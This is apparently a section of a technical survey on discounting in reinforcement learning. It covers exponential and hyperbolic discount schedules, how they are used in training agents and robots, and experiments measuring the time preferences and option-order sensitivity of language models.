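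Lowering γ acts as regularization, the standard machine-learning practice of adding a penalty to prevent overfitting. This penalty affects each state in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so it has no effect on states the agent never visited. Amit and colleagues therefore predicted that lowering γ would help less when the data cover the states unevenly, and their experiments on small grids confirmed this. A standard penalty on the size of the parameters worked about as well in these grids.

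They also trained networks to control simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience, and scored them by undiscounted reward. With all 200,000 steps, a γ around 0.99 was best. With fewer steps, lower values generally did better, though the results varied widely between robots.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, derive a bound that accounts for the task's structure. A short horizon does little harm if the agent's actions hardly affect which state comes next, or if all states have similar values. For example, a recommender system can use γ = 0 if its current recommendations don't affect how well later ones work.

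Lefebvre and Durand also find that agents that see less of their environment may need less foresight. They generated 10,000 random problems with ten states each. As they made more of the states look alike to the agent, the γ above which the best policy stops changing tended to fall, and it reached 0 when all the states looked the same. They also trained networks to balance a pole on a cart. With exact sensors, the highest γ tested, 0.98, did best. With moderate sensor noise, a lower γ could do better, and with heavy noise none of the networks learned the task.

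### Discounting and gathering information

The agents in those random problems could not recover the missing information. When an agent can give up reward to learn more, heavy discounting may make it stop gathering information too early. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) tested two planners at four discount factors. One counts only rewards, and the other also receives a bonus for reducing its uncertainty.

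In the Diagnosis task, the agent has to identify which of four conditions is present. Each test deducts 1 point and is right 80% of the time. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 50. In the Bandit task, the agent can inspect four options before choosing one, and each inspection deducts 0.5 points. The best option earns 10 points and the others earn 1. The table shows how often each planner gave the right answer in 500 runs.

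| γ | Diagnosis, with bonus | Diagnosis, rewards only | Bandit, with bonus | Bandit, rewards only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86.4% | 88.0% | 59.2% | 64.0% |
| 0.95 | 89.2% | 88.2% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| 0.99 | 97.2% | 90.2% | 85.6% | 63.6% |
| 1.0 | 97.4% | 89.6% | 86.2% | 70.0% |

At γ = 0.9 and 0.95, the bonus made only a small difference, which may be due to chance. At 0.99 and above, it made the planner much more accurate. Between γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, this planner's average number of tests in Diagnosis rose from 6 to 10, and its inspections in Bandit from 2 to 5. In a third task, Tiger, which has only one way to gather information, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ.

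Each observation delays the agent's reward, and discounting lowers the value of a delayed reward. Delaying a reward of 10 by one step lowers its value by 0.5 at γ = 0.95, as much as an inspection subtracts in Bandit, but by only 0.1 at γ = 0.99. This loss is a likelier explanation for the effect of heavy discounting than the one Cooper and Velasquez give, which is that the effective horizon becomes shorter than the number of observations the agent needs. At γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 steps, and the planner with the bonus used only about 10 tests when it was patient.

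Each test reduced the reward, so more accurate answers did not always raise it much. In Diagnosis at γ = 0.99, the bonus raised accuracy by 7 percentage points but the average reward by only 0.09. In Bandit, it raised the average reward by 0.70. Both planners knew the exact rules of the tasks, so a low γ could not help them by preventing overfitting.

### Training for 100 steps and scoring on 1,000

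Researchers often train simulated robots with γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, and then score them by their total reward over episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In a 1,000-step episode, the last reward has a weight of about 0.00004 in the discounted return from the first step, but a weight of 1 in the score.

Tessler and Mannor (2020) examined this mismatch in *Reward Tweaking* using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its total reward was highest when they trained it with γ at about 0.99. A lower γ made it too short-sighted, and a higher one made training unstable. A short horizon works fairly well here because Hopper earns reward at every step for moving forward without falling, so actions that are good for the next 100 steps are usually good for all 1,000.

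Another experiment suggests that noise is only part of the problem with a high γ. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) tested PPO with five values of γ from 0.95 to 1 on robot tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps. PPO is a widely used algorithm that trains one network to choose actions (the actor) and another to estimate values (the critic). The best value of γ was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually did worse.

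Zhang and colleagues then gave the critic extra samples of what could happen after each action, which should have made its training targets less noisy. At γ = 1, the extra samples significantly worsened performance in four of six tasks, whereas at γ = 0.99 they mostly did no harm. The researchers conclude that predicting rewards far ahead also makes it harder for networks to learn useful internal features.

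More recent work still treats γ as a compromise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trains agents to adjust the settings of another algorithm while it runs, and finds that a larger γ helps with long horizons but makes learning less stable. *XQCfD* (2026) sets the effective horizon to a fifth of the episode length, with a minimum of 20 steps and a maximum of 200. An episode of 1,000 steps therefore gets γ = 0.995. An episode of 10,000 steps would get the same γ, with an effective horizon of only a fiftieth of its length.

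### The missing factor in policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods, including PPO, make actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. To maximize the discounted return from the start of an episode, the algorithm should multiply the update for step t by γ^t, because the return from that step is discounted by that factor. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.0066 at step 500, so the agent would learn almost nothing from the second half of a long episode. As Zhang and colleagues note, engineers usually leave out this factor but still use a discounted critic.

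If the network can learn the best action separately for every state, this omission does not change which policy is best. Exponential discounting is time-consistent, so the best action in a state does not depend on when the agent reaches it. The omission matters when the network has to compromise between states.

Suppose steps 0 and 200 look the same to the network, so it must take the same action at both. Action A earns 1 point at step 0 and nothing at step 200. Action B earns nothing at step 0 and 2 points at step 200. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return from the start is 1 for A and 0.27 for B, so an agent that maximized it would choose A. Without the factor γ^t, training weights both steps equally, so the agent learns to choose B.

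The same agent can still be impatient within a single decision. If it can take 1 point now or wait 200 steps for 2 points, the critic values the later reward at 0.27, so the agent learns to take the 1. Its training therefore matches neither the discounted return from the start nor the undiscounted total. What this kind of update optimizes is an open problem, according to Zhang and colleagues.

They suggest that leaving out the factor helps in practice because the network learns useful features from the late steps. To find a case where leaving it out hurts, they built tasks in which rewards change sign after a certain step, so that late experience contradicts early experience. In these tasks, the version with the factor achieved a higher discounted return.

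### Reward tweaking

Training with a high γ was unstable, so Tessler and Mannor changed the rewards instead. Their agent still maximizes a discounted return, but it receives substitute rewards meant to make it do well on the original undiscounted total. Suitable rewards exist for every γ above 0. The simplest method is to divide the reward at step t by γ^t, which cancels the discount. But at γ = 0.99 this would multiply the last reward of a 1,000-step episode by about 23,000, which is unlikely to make training more stable.

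Tessler and Mannor's program instead learns the substitute rewards while the agent trains. It compares pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour and adjusts the substitute rewards so that the stretch with the higher total original reward also has the higher discounted return.

In one example grid, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a wall, but only 0.5 points for each step in a puddle. With a discount factor γ below about 0.7, an ordinary agent stays in the puddle and ends up with −11 points, whereas the best route gives −6.5. With suitable substitute rewards, even an agent that considers only the next reward would take the best route.

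For Hopper at γ = 0.99, the method raised the average score from about 3,200 to about 3,400, a small gain based on only five training runs per setting. The program learned from stretches of at most 100 steps, so it had to extrapolate to the rest of the episode. The method also improved results at lower values of γ, but it did not fix the instability above 0.99, and it needs much more computation.

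### Language models

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, each token is usually one step. In *CDE* (2025), the reward is 0 at every token except the last, where the model receives the reward for the whole answer. With γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer would be discounted to 0.61 over 500 tokens and to 0.007 over 5,000. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) notes that developers commonly set γ to 1 so that training does not penalize long answers.

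*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) considers starting with a γ below 1 and gradually raising it, but rejects this for language models because discounting would weaken the reward at the end of the answer, which is often the only reward, and the scale of the rewards would keep changing during training. Ayoub and colleagues are an exception, since they experimented with γ slightly below 1 to shorten the models' reasoning.

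With γ = 1, the end of the episode limits the horizon. In the set-up Ayoub and colleagues describe, an episode ends when the model produces a stop token or reaches a maximum length, and the undiscounted return is the probability of a correct answer. This set-up is the fixed-lifetime schedule from Lattimore and Hutter's catalogue. Developers can lengthen the horizon without changing γ by raising the maximum length from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, or by letting an episode cover a whole project instead of a single answer.

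Another setting, λ, looks like a discount factor but has a different purpose. PPO commonly calculates each token's credit by adding up the critic's prediction errors from that token onward, with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a direct weight of only 0.000035 in the credit for a token 200 steps earlier. The rest of that token's credit has to come through the critic's estimates of how well the answer is going.

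If the value estimates are exact, the average credit is the same at every λ, so λ does not bias the model toward early rewards. But if they are poor, the model may fail to learn from a distant reward even at γ = 1.

### Training discounts and time preferences

The planners of Lamont and colleagues and of Cooper and Velasquez use γ every time they choose an action, so a change to γ directly changes how they trade early rewards against late ones. A trained policy network turns a situation into an action without using γ, which influences the network only through the updates during training.

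This influence can produce the short-sightedness that the formula predicts, as it does in the puddle. But in Tetris, lowering γ greatly improved the score over a whole game because it made up for errors in learning. With perfect training, lowering γ could not improve the score, since no policy can have a higher undiscounted total than the one that is optimal at γ = 1.

The break-even delay of 229 steps, for γ = 0.99 and a later reward ten times as large as the earlier one, therefore applies to an agent that maximizes its discounted return exactly. A trained network may wait longer if its rewards already reflect long-run success, or not as long if its critic estimates distant rewards inaccurately. If the network never faced such a choice in training, γ alone does not determine what it will do. To measure its time preference, researchers have to offer it choices between earlier and later rewards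 and vary only the delay.

Some agents have no single γ to compare with their behaviour. For example, *AdaGamma* (2026) trains agents with a learned discount factor that varies from state to state.

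## Training agents with non-exponential schedules

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on the Bellman update, which works only if the agent's discount weights at the next step are a rescaled copy of its current ones. A sliding hyperbolic schedule does not meet this condition, so the next state's value is not enough to calculate the current state's value.

Suppose κ = 1. One state gives a reward of 1 immediately, and another gives a reward of 2 after one step, so both states have a value of 1. One step earlier, the first reward is worth 1/2 and the second 2/3. An algorithm that stores only the states' values cannot determine which state the agent should move to.

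### Learning many discount factors at once

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, get around this problem with an identity:

∫₀¹ γ^(κt) dγ = 1/(1 + κt)

For κ = 1, the hyperbolic weight at delay t is the average of γ^t over all discount factors γ between 0 and 1. (In the derivation from an unknown risk, each γ corresponds to one possible level of risk.) The hyperbolic value of a policy is therefore the average of its exponential values. Each exponential value has its own Bellman equation, so an ordinary algorithm can learn it.

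A program cannot learn infinitely many value functions, so it learns a few and takes a weighted sum. In Fedus and colleagues' Atari settings, a single network processes the game screen and feeds ten small output layers, one for each discount factor γ. Each layer estimates the value of every action and learns from its own one-step errors. To choose an action under hyperbolic discounting, the agent multiplies each estimate by the gap between neighbouring values of γ, adds the results for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

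The average is exact only if all the value functions describe the same policy. Standard Q-learning, on which the method builds, normally computes each value function as if the next action will be the best one for that function's own discount factor. In the earlier lunch example, with κ = 1, the short route leads past a doughnut shop worth 10 to a café worth 18. The café is the better destination when γ is above about 0.75, and the doughnut shop is better when γ is lower. Averaging the best values for each γ gives the short route a value of 3.26, which is more than either the café (3) or the doughnuts (2.5) is worth from the start. The agent takes the short route and ends up buying doughnuts, as the naive Alice did.

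If all the value functions instead learn from the action the agent will actually take next, the short route gets its true value of 2.5, so the agent prefers the detour, worth 2.57, as the sophisticated Beth did. If training converges, each action is the best one under the current weights, given what the agent will do later, so the policy is an equilibrium among the agent's selves. Fixed weights can produce either naive or sophisticated behaviour, depending on which next action the updates use.

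### What the hyperbolic agents achieved

Fedus and colleagues first tested their method in Pathworld, where the agent chooses once among several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. The agent risks dying at every step. The risk per step is constant within an episode but varies between episodes, averaging 0.05. The true value of path i is then i/(1 + 0.05i²), which is highest for paths 4 and 5, at 2.22.

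The hyperbolic estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, while every exponential agent had an error of at least 0.566. The exponential agent with γ = 0.975 still chose the right path. When the risk followed a uniform distribution with the same average, the hyperbolic error rose to 0.235, only slightly below the 0.266 for γ = 0.975. The agent decides only once in Pathworld, so these results cannot show whether it would keep to a plan.

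The researchers then tested their method on Atari video games, a standard benchmark, by adding it to Rainbow, an algorithm that combines several improvements to Q-learning. The new agent, Hyper-Rainbow, beat Rainbow in 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs per game. To find out why, they built Multi-Rainbow, which learns the same set of value functions but chooses actions using a single fixed discount factor. Multi-Rainbow did nearly as well, so most of the benefit came from learning about many horizons, probably because the extra predictions help the network learn useful features of the game.

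Multi-Rainbow scored higher than Rainbow in 39 of the 60 games, lower in 18 and the same in 3. Some differences were large, with the score rising from about 11,800 to 65,000 in Seaquest and falling from about 21,600 to 900 in Private Eye. The extra value functions also improved a simpler algorithm, C51, in 9 of 10 games. They combined poorly with prioritized replay, a part of Rainbow that makes the agent learn more often from experiences it predicted badly.

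We can learn little about hyperbolic preferences from these experiments. Discount factors very close to 1 can make training unstable, so the listed settings cap them at 0.99, with κ = 0.01. Cutting off the average at 0.99 multiplies the hyperbolic weight at delay t by a further 0.99^t. A reward 500 steps away then has about 0.1% of the weight of an immediate one, compared with 17% under the true hyperbola and 0.7% under exponential discounting with γ = 0.99. If Hyper-Rainbow used the same settings, it discounted delayed rewards more steeply than an ordinary exponential agent. In Pathworld, lowering the cap from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the error from 0.002 to 0.233.

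### A clock that restarts at every step

In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl object that Fedus and colleagues use a static value function and policy. The agent combines its value functions with the same weights at every step, so it always acts as if the episode had just begun.

Schultheis and colleagues make time an input to the value function. At time t, they give a reward at a later time τ the weight S(τ)/S(t), where S(t) is the probability of surviving to time t. This agent updates its beliefs about an unknown risk, so its plans are stable. They derive a continuous-time Bellman equation for this agent and train a network to satisfy it at randomly chosen states and times.

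In one of two simulated tasks, the agent can spend its income for immediate reward or invest it and collect interest. It spends at first, when the risk of termination may be high, and begins to invest after surviving for a while. In the other task, it moves along a line between a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. It goes to the small reward first and later leaves for the large one. An exponential agent's policy does not change with time in either task.

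The paper calls these changes preference reversals, but the agent planned them from the start. In the reversal between 1 at step 10 and 1.5 at step 11, by contrast, the agent abandons its plan. The method requires a known model of the environment and a finite set of actions. It can also be run backwards to infer a person's discount schedule from when they switch actions, though this has so far been tested only on simulated data.

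### Weights that change with elapsed time

Moghimi and colleagues keep the idea of learning many value functions but change how the agent combines them. If wᵢ is the original weight on discount factor γᵢ, the weight after t steps is

wᵢ,ₜ = wᵢγᵢ^t / (w₁γ₁^t + w₂γ₂^t + …)

If an agent starts with equal weights on γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the value function for 0.9 has 99.7% of the weight after ten steps, and the agent is almost as patient as an exponential agent with γ = 0.9. In the choice between rewards of 1 and 1.5, a hyperbolic agent with changing weights therefore waits for the 1.5 as planned, whereas one with fixed weights takes the 1.

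The same paper combines discounting with attitudes to risk. In a small grid, an agent can move only up or right and must choose one of six targets. Reaching target n takes 2n moves, and its reward is delayed by 2n − 1 steps. The first four columns of the next table give the possible payoffs (paired payoffs are equally likely) and the values to an agent that cares only about the average. The last two columns are for a strongly risk-averse agent, which gives most weight to the worse outcome.

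| Target | Payoffs | Average, γ = 0.8 | Average, κ = 1 | Risk-averse, γ = 0.8 | Risk-averse, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 or 0 | 16.0 | **10.0** | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 70 or 0 | **17.9** | 8.8 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 40 or 10 | 8.2 | 4.2 | 3.74 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 20 | 4.2 | 2.5 | **4.19** | 2.50 |
| 5 | 70 or 20 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.15 | 2.46 |
| 6 | 40 or 30 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.88 | **2.79** |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the first agent choose an earlier target and the risk-averse agent a later one. With milder risk aversion, the exponential agent chooses target 3 and the hyperbolic agent chooses target 5, so the six combinations produce six different plans. All these values are calculated with delay measured from the start. If the mildly risk-averse hyperbolic agent instead measured delay from its current step, it would set out for target 5 but switch to target 3 after two moves.

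Another experiment is weaker evidence that agents need hyperbolic weights. An investor can buy one goal halfway through a 30-period task or save for another, worth twice as much, at the end. The hyperbolic agent bought the early goal in 44% of simulations, compared with 28% for an exponential agent with γ = 0.99. Moghimi and colleagues conclude that exponential discounting does not capture the reversal. But rewards arrive on only two dates, so only the ratio of their weights matters, and an exponential agent with γ of about 0.98 would have the same ratio.

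They then trained agents on 50 Atari games, with κ = 0.05, ten discount factors and three runs per game. The table compares their agent with four others.

| Compared with | Games won, of 50 | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 39 | 18.1% |
| Fixed weights, with elapsed time as an input | 33 | 8.0% |
| Ten value functions, acting on the largest γ | 36 | 17.0% |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 40 | 51.3% |

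The median improvement over fixed weights shrinks by more than half when the other agent can also observe the time. The two agents in the last rows could not observe the time, which may explain some of their disadvantage.

The approximation may explain part of the remaining gain. The formula, taken from the code of Fedus and colleagues, sets the smallest of the ten discount factors to 0 and gives it a third of the total weight. An immediate reward therefore counts 54% more than one a step later, whereas under the intended hyperbola it would count only 5% more. An agent with fixed weights has this bias at every step. With changing weights, the bias disappears after the first step, because 0^t is then zero. The comparison therefore reflects the removal of an accidental bias as well as the effect of keeping to the original schedule. The game scores also count late points as much as early ones,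 so they do not measure how well either agent maximizes a hyperbolic return.

Moghimi and colleagues describe an agent with fixed weights as "effectively fighting its future selves". Their own agent avoids this conflict by pursuing the first self's objective throughout. The algorithm evaluates every later action using the first self's weights, so the agent behaves as if it had precommitted, without needing an outside device to bind it.

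That is only one possible answer. If the hyperbolic discounting comes from an unknown risk, the changing weights are correct, since they reflect what the agent has learned by surviving. But if it describes preferences that change over time, the agent's later preferences differ from its earlier ones, and there is no obvious reason to let the earlier ones override them.

### Learning an equilibrium among selves

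The alternative is to let each self keep its own discount weights and look for a policy from which no self would deviate alone. Ko and Huh do this with an algorithm that never uses the value of the next state.

In the first stage, a neural network learns a rough policy. The program simulates many runs, calculates how a small change in each network parameter would affect the discounted total, and adjusts the parameters to increase it. In the second stage, the program freezes this policy, simulates new runs from the current state with discount weights that start from the current time, and calculates how a small change in the state would affect the total. If the state is the agent's wealth, for example, this derivative is the value to the current self of one more unit of savings.

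The program picks the action with the best combination of immediate reward and effect on the future, using the derivative to value that effect. For example, an agent deciding how much to consume would stop when consuming another unit is worth as much as saving it. The simulated runs include the later selves' actions under the frozen policy, so the current self plans around those actions, as a sophisticated agent does. The result is close to an equilibrium if the first stage came close to one and the estimated derivative is accurate. Ko and Huh prove a bound on the remaining error under these conditions and some technical ones.

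They tested the algorithm on three problems with known solutions. In the first, the agent steers towards a target while its estimated risk of termination falls. In the second, it divides wealth between consumption and investment under hyperbolic discounting. In the third, it consumes a resource while κ changes over time. The table gives the average error in the learned actions over ten runs, for one setting of the first and third problems.

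| Method | Target | Consumption | Investment | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.251 | 0.466 | 0.539 | 0.268 |
| Network fitted to the problem's equations (PINN) | 1.11 | 0.067 | 0.047 | 0.264 |
| Network fitted to backward equations (deep BSDE or BSVIE) | 0.195 | 0.064 | 0.041 | 1.29 |
| Ko and Huh, first stage only | 0.038 | 0.232 | 0.312 | 0.115 |
| Ko and Huh, both stages | 0.015 | 0.0035 | 0.00000006 | 0.0064 |

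The second stage reduces the error in consumption to about 1/67 of what the first stage leaves. The tiny investment error is less relevant, because in the standard version of this problem the best way to invest does not depend on the discount schedule. The comparison with PPO is uneven because the new algorithm can differentiate through a simulator of the environment, while PPO learns only from experience. PPO does badly even on the target problem, where the Bellman equation still holds, so non-exponential discounting cannot be the only cause of its errors.

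The method's main limitation is that it needs a differentiable simulator or a learned model that can replace one. Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, avoid this requirement by learning from observed trajectories. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It first holds fixed a set of auxiliary functions, which describe how later outcomes look from earlier times and states. Building these functions into the reward turns the problem into an ordinary time-consistent one, and the algorithm improves the policy by gradient steps. It then holds the policy fixed and updates the auxiliary functions until they match the outcomes the policy produces. A policy that no longer changes under this procedure is an equilibrium.

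Guo and colleagues prove that the updates of the auxiliary functions converge, but not that the whole alternating procedure does. In two financial problems, the learned policies came close to the known equilibria. The first problem was to make a portfolio track a target under non-exponential discounting. The second was to trade off average return against variance, which causes time inconsistency even without non-exponential discounting. The researchers built the known form of the solution into the networks, which made the tests easier than an unfamiliar problem would be. Even so, the learned policy in the tracking problem varied more between runs than it did under exponential discounting.

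Other recent work, including *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) and *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026), looks for equilibria among randomized policies by adding a reward for randomness. Guo and colleagues prefer deterministic policies, partly because the added reward changes the problem and may shift its equilibrium.

### Episodes of unknown length

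An agent may also need non-exponential weights because it does not know how long an episode will last. On an online platform, for example, a visitor may leave after one page or after fifty. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) observes that maximizing the expected total reward is then the same as maximizing an expected weighted sum of rewards, where the weight at step h is the probability that the episode lasts at least h steps.

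The algorithm works backwards from a distant cut-off. At step h it multiplies the value of the next state by γ(h+1)/γ(h), where γ(h) is the weight on step h. This factor is the probability that an episode continues after reaching step h. With weights 1/h², it is 1/4 after the first step, 4/9 after the second and 0.98 after the hundredth. The schedule is time-consistent, so the agent carries out the first self's plan.

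Mandal and colleagues prove upper bounds on the agent's regret while it learns how the environment works. With exponential weights, the bound on total regret over T episodes grows roughly as √T, so reducing the bound on average regret per episode tenfold takes about 100 times as many episodes. With weights 1/h², the total bound grows roughly as T^(2/3), and the same reduction takes about 1,000 times as many. The bounds require weights with a finite sum, which excludes the plain hyperbola. If the agent must also estimate the distribution of episode lengths, the bound for exponential weights stays the same up to logarithmic factors, but the bound for 1/h² weakens to T^(3/4).

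These limits compare the agent with the best policy given the distribution of episode lengths. The paper extends them to a comparison with a policy that is given each episode's length in advance, but that extension cannot hold in general. Suppose episodes last one or two steps with equal probability, and the agent must choose between a reward of 0.5 at the first step and a reward of 1 at the second. The policy that is given the length earns 0.75 on average, while the agent earns at most 0.5 on average, however much it learns.

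In a small simulated taxi task with 100 episodes, the algorithm was compared with versions that assumed a fixed episode length. It had lower regret than all of them under two of three exponential distributions and all three quasi-hyperbolic ones, and did about as well as the best of them in the other cases. The quasi-hyperbolic weights represent an extra chance that the episode ends after the first step, so they give the agent no reason to change its plans.

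### Choosing a horizon for each situation

Samiei and colleagues also learn several value functions at once, each with its own discount factor, but in their agent a small additional network chooses the weights according to the current state. This network learns by reducing the one-step errors of the combined value, which the method treats as undiscounted. The agent's goal is therefore the total reward in the episode, and the discount factors are there to help it learn. If the agent maximized that total exactly, its plans would be time-consistent.

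The researchers first trained agents with one discount factor at a time on three tasks in small grid worlds. The best effective horizons were 16 to 32 steps for collecting scattered items, and anything from 32 to 512 steps for reaching a distant goal. The best horizon was 128 steps for a task that combined a jackpot available for a limited time with smaller rewards in four rooms. They then gave the adaptive agent all three tasks in sequence, for 4,000 episodes each.

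In ten runs, the agent earned between 36 and 40 points per episode in every task, close to the score achieved with the best single discount factor. It always learned to collect the jackpot, worth 36 points, but was less reliable at collecting the remaining 4. In the last task, the mixer favoured one of the three best discount factors in four runs and worse ones in five. The researchers also helped the agent at each change of task by resetting its exploration and giving it a learning rate chosen for the new task. A robot or program in ordinary use would have to detect the change itself.

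## Time preferences measured in language models

The discount factor used in training is a poor guide to how a language model weighs early rewards against late ones, partly because developers usually set it to 1. Researchers therefore test the model as psychologists test people, by offering it choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. They hold the delay fixed and vary the later sum until the model is equally likely to choose either option, and they call that sum the indifference point. If the indifference point is $2,000 in a year against $1,000 now, money a year away has a weight of 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. Researchers can repeat this for other delays and fit an exponential or a hyperbolic curve to the weights.

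Measurements at a single delay cannot distinguish hyperbolic from exponential discounting. If the weight is 0.5 at 12 months, a hyperbolic curve through that point gives a weight of 1/6 at 60 months and an indifference point of $6,000. An exponential curve gives a weight of 1/32 and an indifference point of $32,000.

### GPT-4o's discount curve

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's choices and took its midpoint as the indifference point. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's discount weights closely, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Hyperbolic fits were more accurate in larger models, while exponential fits were less accurate.

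Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models "place considerable weight on future value". But the shape of the curve alone does not establish this, because the weight on distant rewards also depends on κ. A hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 1/61, or about 0.016, while an exponential agent with γ = 0.99 per month gives it a weight of about 0.55.

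Other studies differ on whether models are more or less patient than people. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated that GPT discounted money at roughly 170% to 220% a year, depending on the language of the questions, and called these rates notably larger than documented ones. Every model tested in *LLM economicus?* (2024) discounted more steeply than people did, over delays from one month to 50 years.

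Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found the opposite with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. They then repeated the test, varying the later sum in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model's answer flipped. The table shows what a dollar due in a year is worth today, calculated from their estimates of κ per day and the yearly rates from 2023.

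| Who chose | Method | κ per day | Value today of $1 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | questionnaire | 0.0016 | 63 cents |
| Qwen3-4B | questionnaire | 0.0025 | 52 cents |
| GPT (2023) | yearly rate fitted to choices | – | 31 to 37 cents |
| People | questionnaire | 0.013 | 17 cents |
| Qwen3-4B | search for the flip (median) | 0.018 | 13 cents |

Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, looks much more patient than people by one method and slightly less patient by the other. The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. The 2023 GPT model was patient compared with the questionnaire's figure for people, although the researchers who tested it thought its discount rates were unusually high.

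When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the search found a flip in 10 of the 27 questions, compared with 26 when it answered directly. A single discount rate summarizes some of its answers poorly. In one case it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, which would require a κ of more than 2.7 per day. In another, while playing a heroin user, it wrote that it would prefer $14 today but then chose $280 in 19 days.

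### Models with no regular curve

In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked open-weight models to choose between an earlier sum of money and a later one. The sums ranged from $6 to $85 and the delays from one week to six months. The researchers recorded how often each model chose the later sum and fitted a surface showing how this depended on the delay and on the premium, the percentage by which the later sum exceeded the earlier one.

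Under both exponential and hyperbolic discounting, a longer delay requires a larger premium. In the hyperbolic break-even formula, the premium equals κ times the delay if the earlier sum is available today. For Qwen3-4B, however, the required premium fell as the delay grew, and most of the other models also lacked the expected pattern. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, whose required premium rose with the delay whether or not it reasoned before answering, though reasoning changed the size of the increase.

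This may not contradict the smooth curves in *Utility Engineering*, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve. Their result about hyperbolic fits therefore applies only to the models they kept, and many of the models in *Sparks of Rationality* might have been excluded. This exclusion is probably the most important difference between the studies.

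Model size may also contribute, since Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences in general. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because a model with 8 billion parameters showed the clearest pattern in *Sparks of Rationality*, which also tested a model with 70 billion.

The questions also differed. One set offered later sums of up to 30 times the earlier one, at delays of up to five years, which makes a broad trend easy to see. Many of the choices in *Sparks of Rationality* offered premiums of 17% to 43% for waiting at most six weeks. A model with κ = 0.0025 per day would need a premium of only about 11% to wait six weeks, so it would always wait on these questions, and the slope of its discount curve could not be estimated from its answers. An occasional mistake could then change the fit considerably. Occasional mistakes would not explain a model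 that often chose the earlier sum.

### Instructions and the order of the options

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested whether instructions could change models' choices. They gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a small sum soon and 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each model for the number of the first choice where it would wait. Each answer corresponded to a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They then compared the average discount factor when the prompt told the model to be "future-oriented" with the average when it said to be "present-oriented".

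The largest possible difference was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to it. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, moved in the wrong direction. These two reasoning models also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient when the prompt described a national disaster. None of the models responded to being told which country they lived in.

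A large difference shows that a model understands and follows the instruction, not that it has a time preference of its own. A model with a strong, stable preference might score badly on this measure. The scale is also too coarse to identify patient models. If 0.95 is the ratio of 19 cents soon to 20 cents in four weeks, even the most patient answer on the list is compatible with requiring money to nearly double in a year.

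GPT-4o's answers on this test were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compared such models to random number generators. But in *Utility Engineering*, the same model's choices followed a smooth hyperbolic discount curve. In that study it only had to choose between two options, while in this test it had to work through a list and name the point at which it would switch. The scatter may therefore reflect difficulty with the list format.

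The order of the options can affect a model's choice more than the sums offered. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a payment of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years, using 960 variations of the prompt for each model. The table shows how often three of the models chose the ten-year option when the prompt gave no deadline.

| Model | Ten-year option listed second | Ten-year option listed first |
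|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option came second. Averaged over both orders, it chose one investment 55% of the time, which looks like near-indifference between the two. Researchers, including Mazeika and colleagues, routinely swap the options and average the answers. This stops order from favouring either option, but a model that ignores the content can have the same average as one that is indifferent. GPT-5.4 did respond to the content, choosing the ten-year payment 62.5% of the time at $100,000 and every time at $300,000.

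Other versions of the prompt set a deadline of one, two or five years, which only the six-month payment could meet. The model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied most closely, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, still chose the ten-year payment about half the time, because it almost always picked the option listed first. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 almost always chose the six-month payment.

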